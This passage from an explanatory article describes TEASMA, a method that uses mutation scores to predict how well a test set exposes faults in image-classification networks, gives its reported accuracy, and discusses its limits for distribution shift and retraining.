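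4. Score the new test set on the same mutants and read the predicted rate off the curve, with a margin of error.

Across seven networks and six image datasets, the predictions followed the actual rates closely, with an R² of at least 0.94 (1 would be a perfect linear fit). The typical prediction error was 0.09, so when the predicted rate is 0.80, the actual rate is usually between about 0.7 and 0.9. Scores based on surprise or on coverage of the input space gave errors about twice as large. The shapes of the curves varied greatly between networks, so a mutation score of 0.8 may indicate a thorough test for one network and a weak one for another.

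Abbasishahkoo and colleagues argue that a team can trust a high accuracy on a test set when the set's predicted fault detection rate is high. That is reasonable if the set also resembles the inputs the network will receive in use. A high rate alone doesn't make accuracy on the set a good estimate of accuracy on the pool. The 200 photographs with 120 errors might well reveal most of the road-sign classifier's faults, but its 40% accuracy on them would be 55 points below its accuracy on the pool.

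The prediction also holds only for inputs like the training data. If a classifier was trained only on summer photographs, TEASMA has no snowy examples from which to learn how well a test set exposes errors on snow. The team would also need a new curve after retraining, because a test set that exposed nearly all of A's faults may expose few of the retrained network's.
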